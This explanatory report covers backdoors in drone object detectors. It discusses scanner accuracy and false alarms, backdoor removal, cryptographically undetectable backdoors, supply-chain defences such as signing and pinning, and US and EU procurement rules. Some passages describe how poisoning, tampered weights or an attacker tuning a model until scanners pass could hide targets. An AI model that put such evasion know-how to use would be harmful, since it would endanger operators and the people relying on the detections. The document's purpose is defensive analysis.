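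Wang and colleagues report that this is 27.32 percentage points better than the best applicable alternative. That margin matches the results for Faster R-CNN alone, where DistScan averaged 95.8 per cent and a method called MIA averaged 68.5. MIA doesn't work on YOLO models. ODSCAN does, but it classified every model in the experiment as clean and so scored 50 per cent throughout. It had done well in TrojAI because many triggers there affected particular objects or classes, whereas the attacks in this experiment had no single victim and target class for it to find.

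DistScan would probably do worse in practice, partly because the researchers set the threshold for each combination of attack, dataset and detector to give the highest accuracy on the same models they were scoring. Each combination also had only 18 clean models. DistScan raised no false alarms on them in most combinations, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none on 18 clean models.

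DistScan's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. It ignores raw predictions with a confidence below 0.0005. Doubling that cut-off for Faster R-CNN on COCO reduced average accuracy from 95 to 68 per cent. In a further experiment with 360 models, which added two detector designs and three older attacks, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, still better than ODSCAN's 0.58 and MIA's 0.73.

The main experiments didn't include an attacker who knew how DistScan works. Such an attacker might be able to keep the mix of predictions normal during training. A dishonest supplier could more easily give the buyer false class counts that match the backdoored model. A backdoor that hides only trucks with a certain mark may shift the overall mix much less than one that makes the detector miss everything.

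### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a test catches 97 per cent of tampered models and correctly passes 97 per cent of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has been tampered with. Among 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with, and the test catches 97 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 3 per cent of the 99,900 clean models, which is 2,997. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{97}{97+2{,}997}\approx 0.031$$

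or about 3 per cent. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away about 31 clean ones for each tampered one. The next table shows how the result depends on how common tampering is.

| Share of models tampered with | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance that a passed model is tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 97% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.03% |
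| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.003% |

Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, and no backdoored detector is known to have been used in service. The one-in-ten row might apply to a supplier that has just discovered intruders on its training server. An alarm would then be strong evidence, so the test is more useful for investigating a particular suspicion than for screening every model on a hub.

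A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. When both tests have the 97 per cent rates and both flag a model, the chance that it has been tampered with rises from 3 to about 51 per cent. In practice the two tests will often make the same mistakes, because a natural backdoor that sets off one trigger-inversion scanner will probably set off another.

The reassuring figures in the last column hold only if the test catches 97 per cent of the backdoors that attackers actually use. A state could download the published scanners and keep adjusting its model until it passed them all. The test might catch almost none of that attacker's backdoors, so a pass would hardly change the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model has been tampered with.

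### Can the buyer remove the backdoor instead?

Since testing is unreliable, a buyer could treat every model as suspect and try to clean it. TrojAI added this task in its second phase and scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

$S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is the accuracy on clean pictures. If cleaning the model cuts $S$ from 95 to 19 per cent and $A$ from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

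The simplest approach in the 2024 image-classification round was pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. Triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time after pruning, and accuracy fell to 51 per cent in models that had never had a backdoor. That loss is too large for a drone maker to accept as a precaution.

A more elaborate method did much better. While the model runs, it compares the model's internal signals for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures and corrects any that look wrong. Triggers worked only 7 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96 to 98 per cent. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. But the method leaves the backdoor in the weights, and it had to learn from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. In a related test, triggers worked 18 per cent of the time with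 suitable reference pictures and 29 per cent with pictures from a different source.

Removal is easier once a scanner has recovered the trigger, because the owner can then retrain the model to ignore it. One TrojAI method for language models reduced the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent this way. Overall, the programme still concluded that complete removal without damage to normal performance is an unsolved problem. The evaluators could measure what remained because they had planted the triggers themselves. The Plover's maker can't measure the success rate of a trigger it has never seen, so it wouldn't know whether the removal had worked.

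### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

In the first, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside the model. The attacker takes any classifier and adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the output changes. Without the key, no tester with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. It doesn't show that the check would stay hidden from someone who examines the network.

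In the second situation, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof for this situation covers much simpler models than a YOLO detector. In the main case, the model's first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a doctored source that looks random to anyone without the key. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

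Neither proof shows that someone could hide a truck from the Plover in this way. A signature depends on the exact values of the input, and a camera on a moving aircraft would almost certainly garble it. But the first proof does rule out a general test that can clear any model by trying inputs, however many the buyer tries.

The main theoretical response has been to remove backdoors without first finding them. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that this could be practical where perfect detection isn't. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, shows how a user can avoid relying on the model's output for a suspicious input by running the model on several random inputs related to it and calculating the right answer from those outputs. A trigger in the original input then has no effect, because the model never receives that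 input. The guarantees require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody has found such a rule for recognising a truck in a photograph.

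## Which engineering measures limit the damage?

Since no test can prove that a model is free of tampering, the Plover's maker has to make tampering harder and limit the harm a bad detector can do. Most of the measures are ordinary software practice. They work well against an attacker who swaps a file, but few help if the detector was already compromised when its supplier finished training it.

### Records and labels

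An AI bill of materials lists the data, base model, software and suppliers behind a model in a form that a computer can search. When someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the maker can use the list to find which detectors used that dataset and which aircraft carry them, although the list doesn't block the attack itself.

Public models seldom come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an open-source generator to produce these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. Only 39 per cent named a training dataset, and just 211 models had a meaningful description. Some of the gaps may come from the generator, which left the same fields empty for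 nearly every model. The score also does not measure whether the entries are true.

A dishonest supplier can put false information in these lists. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, notes that the two main formats record a model's history without cryptographic proof. Repeating the training wouldn't show whether a list is accurate either. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that, for large language models, the same code and data don't produce the same weights twice, and few organisations could afford to try. A compact detector is much cheaper to retrain, but a mismatch still wouldn't prove that the supplier had lied. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would let a publisher prove whether a particular item was in the training data, though this could only rule out bad images that are already known.

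The maker has more control over its own photographs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed basic tests. For labels, a second person can redo a random sample. Suppose the contractor returns 4,000 pictures, and a dishonest freelancer has deleted the box around a truck in 40 of them. If someone relabels a random 5 per cent, or 200 pictures, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered picture is about

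$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

The check would almost certainly expose the original BadDet attack, which needs far more altered pictures than that. It takes at most a few days of labelling. It misses clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct, and any attack already present in the pretrained weights.

### The build machine

The maker can train and convert its detector on a separate computer that has no internet connection and installs only approved software. The maker can also pin each package by recording its exact version and hash, so that the installer rejects anything else. A maker that had pinned an earlier Ultralytics release would not have received the cryptocurrency miner.

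Pinning doesn't help if the approved version is malicious. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new releases regularly. Waiting two weeks before adopting a release is a reasonable compromise and would have avoided all four malicious Ultralytics versions.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* traces the first of those versions to a poisoned cache (a store of files that the project's build system reused) and the later ones to an access token that nobody had revoked. The Plover's maker should therefore start each build from an empty machine and revoke old credentials. A malware scan can't replace these steps, because a package can do harm without running anything that looks like malware. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes harmless-looking code that targets the model itself.

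Using file formats that can't run code is an easier decision, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre finds that they rarely have significant downsides. They keep out malware but not backdoors. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, the maker can open it once on an isolated machine and save the weights in a safer format.

### What a signature proves

Signing starts with a hash, or digital fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one weight gives a completely different result. A detector comes with several files, including its weights, class names and settings. The maker hashes each file and puts the results in a list called a manifest, $M$. A program then combines the manifest with the maker's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature $\sigma$:

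$$M=\big(H(f_1),\dots,H(f_n)\big),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(M)$$

Every Plover stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When an update arrives, the aircraft uses this key to check that $\sigma$ belongs to $M$. It then recalculates each file's hash, compares it with the manifest, and loads the detector only if everything matches. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends another check just before the model goes into memory, since someone could alter the file after installation.

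*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that works this way, with free software to create and check the signatures. A company can sign with its own keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity and records it in a public log. The log would help the company notice a signature it never made, but a military supplier may not want to announce each release and can avoid doing so by using its own keys.

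The manifest has to cover every file in the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out configuration files that also affect how the model runs. On the Plover, an attacker could hide trucks by raising the confidence threshold in an unsigned settings file, without changing the weights.

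A valid signature proves that someone with the private key released these exact files, but not that the model is clean. If an intruder plants a backdoor at the supplier before the supplier signs the model, the manifest contains the hash of the backdoored weights, each Plover calculates the same hash, and the check passes. Google (2025), which helped to develop the signing software, says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered network-management software before its maker signed it, so the infected updates carried a valid signature.

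CoSAI advises producers to sign the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, which leaves an insider less time to alter it in between. Google (2023) also promotes SLSA, a specification that adds information to a signature, such as how the publisher built the file. This record helps investigators, but it doesn't prove the build was clean, as the first compromised Ultralytics releases showed.

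### Signing the converted file

Fine-tuning and conversion both change the file, so the maker has to sign the final version itself. If an outside company does the conversion, its signature shows only who made the converted file. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that a dishonest converter can validly sign its own backdoored version. To catch this, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the two files byte for byte.

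Researchers checked whether outsiders could reproduce the published files in 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use a popular format for compressed language models. None of the repositories recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings. Missing information was the main obstacle. When the researchers supplied two undisclosed details for four repositories, seven of eight compressed files came out identical to the published ones.

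The Plover's maker could record its own compiler version and settings, then repeat the conversion on a second machine with a separately obtained copy of the compiler. If the two files match, a doctored compiler on one machine is unlikely. But a backdoor designed for a standard compiler would appear in both files, so the maker should still test the compiled model on the aircraft's type of chip.

### Updates and earlier versions

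A signature check on the receiving computer would block a false update, like the one at Quantum Systems, if the intruders controlled the update server but not the private key. An attacker who obtains the key can sign anything, so it belongs on a separate device that never connects to the server, and the maker might require two people to use it.

In a staged update, the maker sends a new detector to a few aircraft first. Suppose two of forty Plovers receive it and fly a total of 70 missions in a week. If the update causes a visible fault on one mission in twenty, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-0.95^{70}$, or about 97 per cent. But if the update contains a backdoor and nobody shows those two aircraft the trigger, the trial won't reveal the backdoor. In wartime, a week may be too long when the enemy has changed its camouflage, so the maker might fly the same number of missions in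 one or two days.

Each Plover should keep the previous detector in storage, which takes only a few megabytes, so that the operator can return to it quickly. This works if an intruder altered only the latest release, but not if both versions came from the same compromised weights. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which concerns AI coding tools, makes the related point that weights, unlike an AI tool's stored memory, can't be rolled back to a clean state.

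Rollback could also let an attacker install an old detector with a known fault, because its signature is still genuine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of approved versions. If the Plover's maker signs the registry and each aircraft accepts only versions on the latest copy, an attacker can't simply resend an old release.

### A second detector

A second detector can find a truck that the first one misses, but the result depends on how the drone combines their outputs. If the drone reports a truck when either model detects one, an attacker has to fool both models to hide a truck, but only one to create a false truck. If it requires both models to agree, the reverse is true. A surveillance drone should therefore usually report a truck when either model detects one, although this produces more false alarms. A weapon should require both models to agree before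 it treats a vehicle as a target.

The two models must have different origins. If the Plover's maker fine-tunes two detectors from the same backdoored weights, both inherit the features that respond to the trigger, and fine-tuning may not remove them from either. If the backdoor works 90 per cent of the time, and works on both models or on neither, both will miss the marked truck 90 per cent of the time. If the second detector is unrelated and misses one truck in ten for ordinary reasons, independently of the first, both will miss the truck only $0.9\times0.1$, or 9 per cent, of the time.

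Models bought from two companies may still share an origin, such as the same public YOLO weights. The maker can ask each supplier which base model it used. Some tools also estimate a model's ancestry from its weights, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives Cisco's Model Provenance Kit as an example for language models. The paper warns that knowing a model's ancestry doesn't show that the model is safe, but here the maker only needs to know whether the two models are related.

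Two models with unrelated weights can still share a weakness if both learned from COCO. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which versions of the same program written by separate teams failed together, and concludes that developers should measure diversity rather than assume it. Nagao (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offers two such measures for object detectors and uses them in a driving simulator to choose models with complementary errors. These measures would help with ordinary mistakes, but two detectors could make very different mistakes on clean images and still share a backdoor.

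On SCOUT, running a second detector of the same size after the first would raise the time per frame from about 21 to 29 milliseconds, which still allows roughly 35 frames a second. That is fast enough for the Plover's camera, though running both uses more power. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that combining several models may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

Two detectors that read the same camera both fail if its picture is bad, and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that all rely on the same faulty evidence. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, can reduce this risk. It might show a truck's warm engine, and a painted trigger may not appear in its picture at all, so it can help even if both detectors started with the same model weights. But it adds cost and weight, and it may miss a truck that has been parked overnight.

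### Monitoring, fixed limits and operators

The maker can also monitor a detector's output for changes, such as a sharp drop in the number of vehicles it reports on a familiar road. This may reveal a broad fault but probably not a single truck that the detector misses. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) looks for triggers in individual pictures, on the premise that a trigger draws most of the model's attention away from ordinary features. It needs no extra training data, but it is meant for vision encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for a larger model, and not for compact detectors like the Plover's.

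A cheaper option is to run an unrelated detector on the recorded video after the drone has landed. An office computer can do this slowly, and a person needs to review only the frames where the detector disagrees with the drone's own model. If the drone's model missed a truck, the check comes too late for that flight but may prevent the same mistake on the next. It won't work for drones that don't return, and armies that won't share their video would have to run it themselves.

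Conventional code can limit what a wrong detection makes the drone do. For example, it can cap the drone's speed, keep it inside a permitted area and use a rangefinder to stop it from getting too close to a target. These limits should run on the flight controller, because a malicious program on the companion computer could alter any code there. They reduce performance somewhat. The code can also warn the operator when a high-confidence track disappears while nothing blocks the camera's view, but that doesn't help with an object that the detector never found.

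Human confirmation can catch a false target, but operators won't be asked to confirm a truck that the detector misses. To find missed targets, they could occasionally check frames in which the detector found nothing. This takes time and needs a radio link, so it doesn't suit a drone that finishes its mission without an operator.

Altered hardware requires other measures. With verified boot, each program that runs at start-up checks the signature of the next one before starting it. Verified boot and signed drivers and firmware together block most altered software around the AI chip, but they can't detect a fault built into the chip's circuits. The maker can look for such a fault by running the same pictures on chips from another manufacturer and comparing the results, but this test would miss a fault that appears only with a trigger.

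### Which measures stop which attacks?

The judgements in the table are rough and apply only if the maker uses each measure correctly. "Visible faults" are problems that show up in normal flying, so they do not include a dormant backdoor.

| Measure | Poisoned data | Backdoored weights | Malicious package | False update | Altered chip or compiler | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Finds affected models later | Finds affected models later | Finds affected builds later | No | Finds affected builds later | Record keeping |
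| Isolated storage and relabelling | Good against false labels | No | No | No | No | Staff time |
| Isolated build and pinned software | No | No | Good | No | Stops a swapped compiler | Slower security fixes |
| File formats without code | No | No | Only code in model files | Only code in model files | No | Very little |
| Signing, checked on the aircraft | No | Only a swap after signing | No | Good | Only a swap after signing | Protecting the key |
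| Verified boot and signed drivers | No | No | No | Good for firmware | Good for drivers, not circuits | Engineering time |
| Staged updates and earlier versions | Visible faults | Visible faults | Visible faults | Visible faults | Visible compiler faults | Slower releases |
| Independent second detector | Good if the data differ | Good if the weights differ | Partial | Partial | Weak on the same chip | Computing power |
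| Second sensor | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak on the same chip | Money and weight |
| Review of recorded video | Partial, after the flight | Partial, after the flight | Partial, after the flight | Partial, after the flight | Partial, after the flight | Staff time and access to video |
| Limits on the flight controller | Dangerous movement only | Dangerous movement only | Dangerous movement only | Dangerous movement only | Dangerous movement only | Some performance |
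| Human confirmation | False targets only | False targets only | False targets only | False targets only | False targets only | Attention and a radio link |

### What should a small maker do first?

Suppose the Plover's maker has twenty employees and can't train a detector from scratch. It should start by signing its releases, keeping the signing key offline and making every aircraft reject unsigned files, because attackers have already reached a drone company's update system and a backdoor planted there doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. The signing software is free, and with only one model to protect, one engineer could probably set it up in a few weeks, along with pinning the training software's versions and moving the build to a separate machine.

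Next, the maker should control its inputs. It should download the pretrained weights from the original publisher, record their hash and source, and keep using that copy until it has a reason to change. It should have a second person relabel a sample of its photographs and test each compiled detector on the actual onboard chip. These steps require little knowledge of machine learning.

The remaining danger is that the publisher's weights already contain a backdoor. The maker can't rule that out, but it can download a second detector with a different origin and run it on recorded flights. An army that relies on the Plover to watch a border has good reason to pay for the second detector on the aircraft as well, and perhaps for a thermal camera. The pipeline company can probably manage with reviewing recorded video, since a missed excavator may still be there on the next flight. It should pay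 for more protection if one missed excavator could cause a serious accident.

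## What do governments and military buyers require?

Few of the measures that would protect the Plover are compulsory. US law now requires the Pentagon to write security rules that cover a model's weights and training data, but the rules must build on a contractor certification scheme that is under review. A European Union law requires protection against poisoned data and models, but only for certain civilian systems and not before December 2027. Most other official documents are advisory.

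### What Congress has ordered

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon in a yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous one, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026).

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. Under the legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address threats including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a saved model file. The Pentagon also had to give Congress a review of its AI security by 31 August. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish either document, so a small supplier may not be able to find out what they contain.

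Section 1513 matters more to the Plover's maker because it is meant to change contracts. It requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and directs the Pentagon to amend its purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the rules are to cover an AI system's weights, its source code, the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate it. That wording covers both the Plover's pretrained weights and the photographs used to train them.

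The section covers only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. That leaves out the publisher of a free model. It also leaves out a labelling contractor two tiers down, unless the new rules make contractors pass the duties on to their suppliers. The framework must give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, and a detector with a few million parameters may not count as one. But the section also calls for security in proportion to the harm that tampering could do, which would raise the priority of a small detector on an important drone. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but not for the contract rules.

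Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, using a standard framework due in June 2027. The framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers built each model. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. An army with forty Plover drones and five trained operators for each would have 200 users. The Pentagon might therefore not have to assess the drone, even though it could have to assess an office chatbot with thousands of users.

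The act also covers AI testing and contracts for intelligence agencies. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes testing standards for common uses of AI, including object detection, and template contract terms on rights to AI datasets. Such terms could give a buyer the right to ask what data a detector was trained on.

The successor act, for fiscal 2027, isn't law yet. The House of Representatives passed its version 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate hasn't voted on its own. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed a final version. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the drafts include provisions on AI procurement and autonomous weapons. A Senate Armed Services Committee summary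 lists faster software purchasing as an aim.

### Certification for contractors

The Pentagon's existing certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), checks a company's network rather than its products. It is meant to verify that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Its middle level uses 110 requirements from a NIST standard, on matters such as passwords, access and logs. Meeting them would make it harder for an intruder to reach the Plover's training server, but none requires anyone to examine a model for a backdoor.

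The scheme also depends on which information counts as sensitive. Army footage might count, but photographs and weights from a public website generally wouldn't. It is less clear how the scheme treats public weights that a maker has trained further on army footage. The Internet Security Alliance has asked the government for guidance on how to classify and handle trained weights, because the existing rules were written for documents and databases.

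In the first phase of CMMC, most companies assess themselves. The second phase, planned for 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to hire an outside assessor. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase on 13 July, as announced in its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Self-assessments remain, the government still inspects some contractors, and all contractors must still protect defence information. A task force set out short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause continued into November.

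Large contractors can still demand certification from their suppliers. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said the companies above them had paused the requirement. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so it has an interest in showing continued demand.

The suspension also affects section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as it can. Another law firm's note, Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, told companies to expect strict requirements. That remains a reasonable reading of the law, but the Pentagon cannot extend CMMC with much confidence while the scheme's owners are still deciding what it should require.

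### Why country of origin is a poor test for a model

US limits on foreign drones are older and more specific. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended similar limits to other federal agencies and to purchases made with federal money. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment before sale, stopped approving new drones and key components made in any foreign country, though it later exempted some.

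Suppose the Plover's maker is American, buys every restricted part in the United States, and fine-tunes a pretrained detector it has downloaded. The drone meets the rules on parts, but nobody has checked who trained the original weights or what images they used. The drone could therefore depend on Chinese data even if it contains no Chinese parts. For example, Objects365, one of the two image collections used to train the standard YOLO26 models, came from researchers at Megvii, a Beijing company that the United States placed under export restrictions in 2019. There is no evidence of anything wrong with those images.

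Section 1532 of the 2026 act applies an origin rule to models. It bars certain AI from defence contracts, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a sensible precaution because it excludes some developers that a hostile government could pressure. The rule doesn't help if an intruder alters an American company's weights, or if someone uploads a tampered copy under a trusted name.

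In US procurement law, "supply chain risk" can also cover more than tampering. In March 2026 the Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the government's use of its models. A California court struck down one of the two designations in August, but an appeals court upheld the other in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

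### Europe's civilian rules

The EU's AI Act deals with tampered models more directly than any of the American rules now in force. Article 15 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to guard against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, and inputs designed to fool the model. High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A detector that protects a gas pipeline from excavators might count as high-risk, while one that only photographs worn insulators for an engineer probably wouldn't. Drones also fall under separate EU aviation law, which makes it harder to tell which systems are covered.

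These duties were to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The act also requires suppliers of AI components to give makers of high-risk systems the information they need, but it exempts most suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence. The Plover's maker would still have to protect its detector against model poisoning, but the publisher of a free detector wouldn't have to give it that information.

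The Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products, including network cameras, but doesn't mention poisoned models. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to check third-party components, list the main software components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A civilian drone maker that suffered a break-in like the one at Quantum Systems would probably have to send a first warning within 24 hours.

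Both laws exclude products intended exclusively for defence or national security. The word "exclusively" matters because the Plover's maker sells the same aircraft to an army and a pipeline company. If the pipeline company's version has to meet the civilian rules, the army may benefit from that work without having asked for it. But the maker could instead build a separate military version, and the army would then have to put its own requirements in the contract.

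### Advice for buyers and operators

Official advice is more detailed than most of the binding rules. In October 2025, Australia and seven partner countries issued voluntary guidance on AI supply chains for any organisation that builds or buys AI, and it was updated in March 2026. Much of it consists of questions for suppliers, such as how they ensure that nobody has maliciously changed a model. It also tells buyers to put security duties in their contracts and require suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency also released the document, and that the guidance urges organisations to require bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software.

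A pipeline company could ask its suppliers these questions before any law requires it. Even if a supplier can't name its base model, the company learns of a gap.

In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published separate advice for infrastructure operators on AI in industrial control systems. The agencies recommend that operators ask vendors how their products use AI, keep people responsible for safety decisions and plan for the system to fail. Such a plan would help if a level-crossing camera's detector went wrong, whether through sabotage or ordinary error.

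### Testing whole machines

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to find ways to attack and assess military AI in working systems. DARPA officials say no such method exists today, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In February 2026 the agency announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems to assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

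TrojAI, the earlier programme on hidden triggers, mostly tested model files. SABER is meant to combine physical attacks, attacks on the AI, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. This is closer to what an enemy would do, and could show whether a laboratory attack still works after the image has passed through a real camera, tracker and flight controller. But SABER is a research programme, so suppliers don't have to pass any test under it, and the Pentagon may keep the most useful results secret.

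The table applies the main measures to one problem, a backdoor in the weights that the Plover's maker downloaded.

| Measure | Army's Plover | Pipeline company's Plover | What it requires for the weights | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA section 1513 | Covered if the maker contracts with the Pentagon | Not covered | Protection against poisoning and tampering, details to come | Law in force, no deadline for contract rules |
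| NDAA section 1533 | Only if it counts as a major system | Not covered | Documentation and testing | Framework due June 2027 |
| CMMC | Covered if the maker handles sensitive information | Not covered | Nothing specific | Outside assessments suspended |
| US limits on foreign drones | Covered | Partly covered | Nothing about tampering | In force |
| EU AI Act | Excluded if only for military use | Possibly covered | Protection against poisoning | Duties start December 2027 or later |
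| Cyber Resilience Act | Excluded if only for military use | Probably covered | General checks on components | Reporting in force, other duties from December 2027 |
| Allied guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Integrity checks and an AI bill of materials | Updated March 2026 |

### Faster purchasing or fuller assurance?

The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC because it judged that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay new equipment. It made the same argument about purchasing in general in a September memo on accounting and contract oversight, summarised in Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*, which states that the department "must buy faster, simpler, and more competitively". Congress has written part of this view into section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit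 of any new security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The costs can be high for a small firm. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment itself and fixing any problems. If the Plover's maker received the same quote and sold forty drones, it would have to add almost $5,000 to the price of each. A company selling 10,000 would add only $20, so a fixed cost like this favours large suppliers.

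Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also objects to assessments that show a company's security at only one moment and wants a more dynamic scheme, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Her objection applies more strongly to AI than to most products, because a CMMC certificate lasts three years, and in that time the Plover's maker would release about twelve versions of its detector.

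Supporters of fuller assurance reply that the threat hasn't gone away. The businessman who was quoted $200,000 asked the Pentagon to identify more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay. He didn't want it "to lower the bar". General Caine has argued that purchasing rules designed for fixed hardware don't suit software that keeps changing, and that they leave it unclear who is responsible when the software fails. Security Boulevard reports that he wants contracts that share the risk between the government and its suppliers.

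The Internet Security Alliance goes further and wants a certification scheme for AI systems, modelled on CMMC and phased in over several years. It argues that common standards would let contractors adopt AI faster, because they would know what counts as safe enough. But its own board questioned whether CMMC has improved security, and it wants any AI version to measure results from the start. Its paper ranks regulation last of the eight AI risks facing defence contractors, which suggests that large companies worry less about the burden than five-person firms do.

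Both sides have a good case on CMMC, but the outcome will do little to stop backdoors in downloaded weights, because neither kind of assessment checks for them. The army could get more for its money by using the Plover's contract to require the source and hash of the pretrained model, signed updates, prompt notice of any break-in, and a copy of the detector that its own specialists can test before conversion. The copy would be the hardest to obtain, because the maker may regard its weights as a trade secret. The other three would cost a small company far less than $200,000, and the army could ask for them now.
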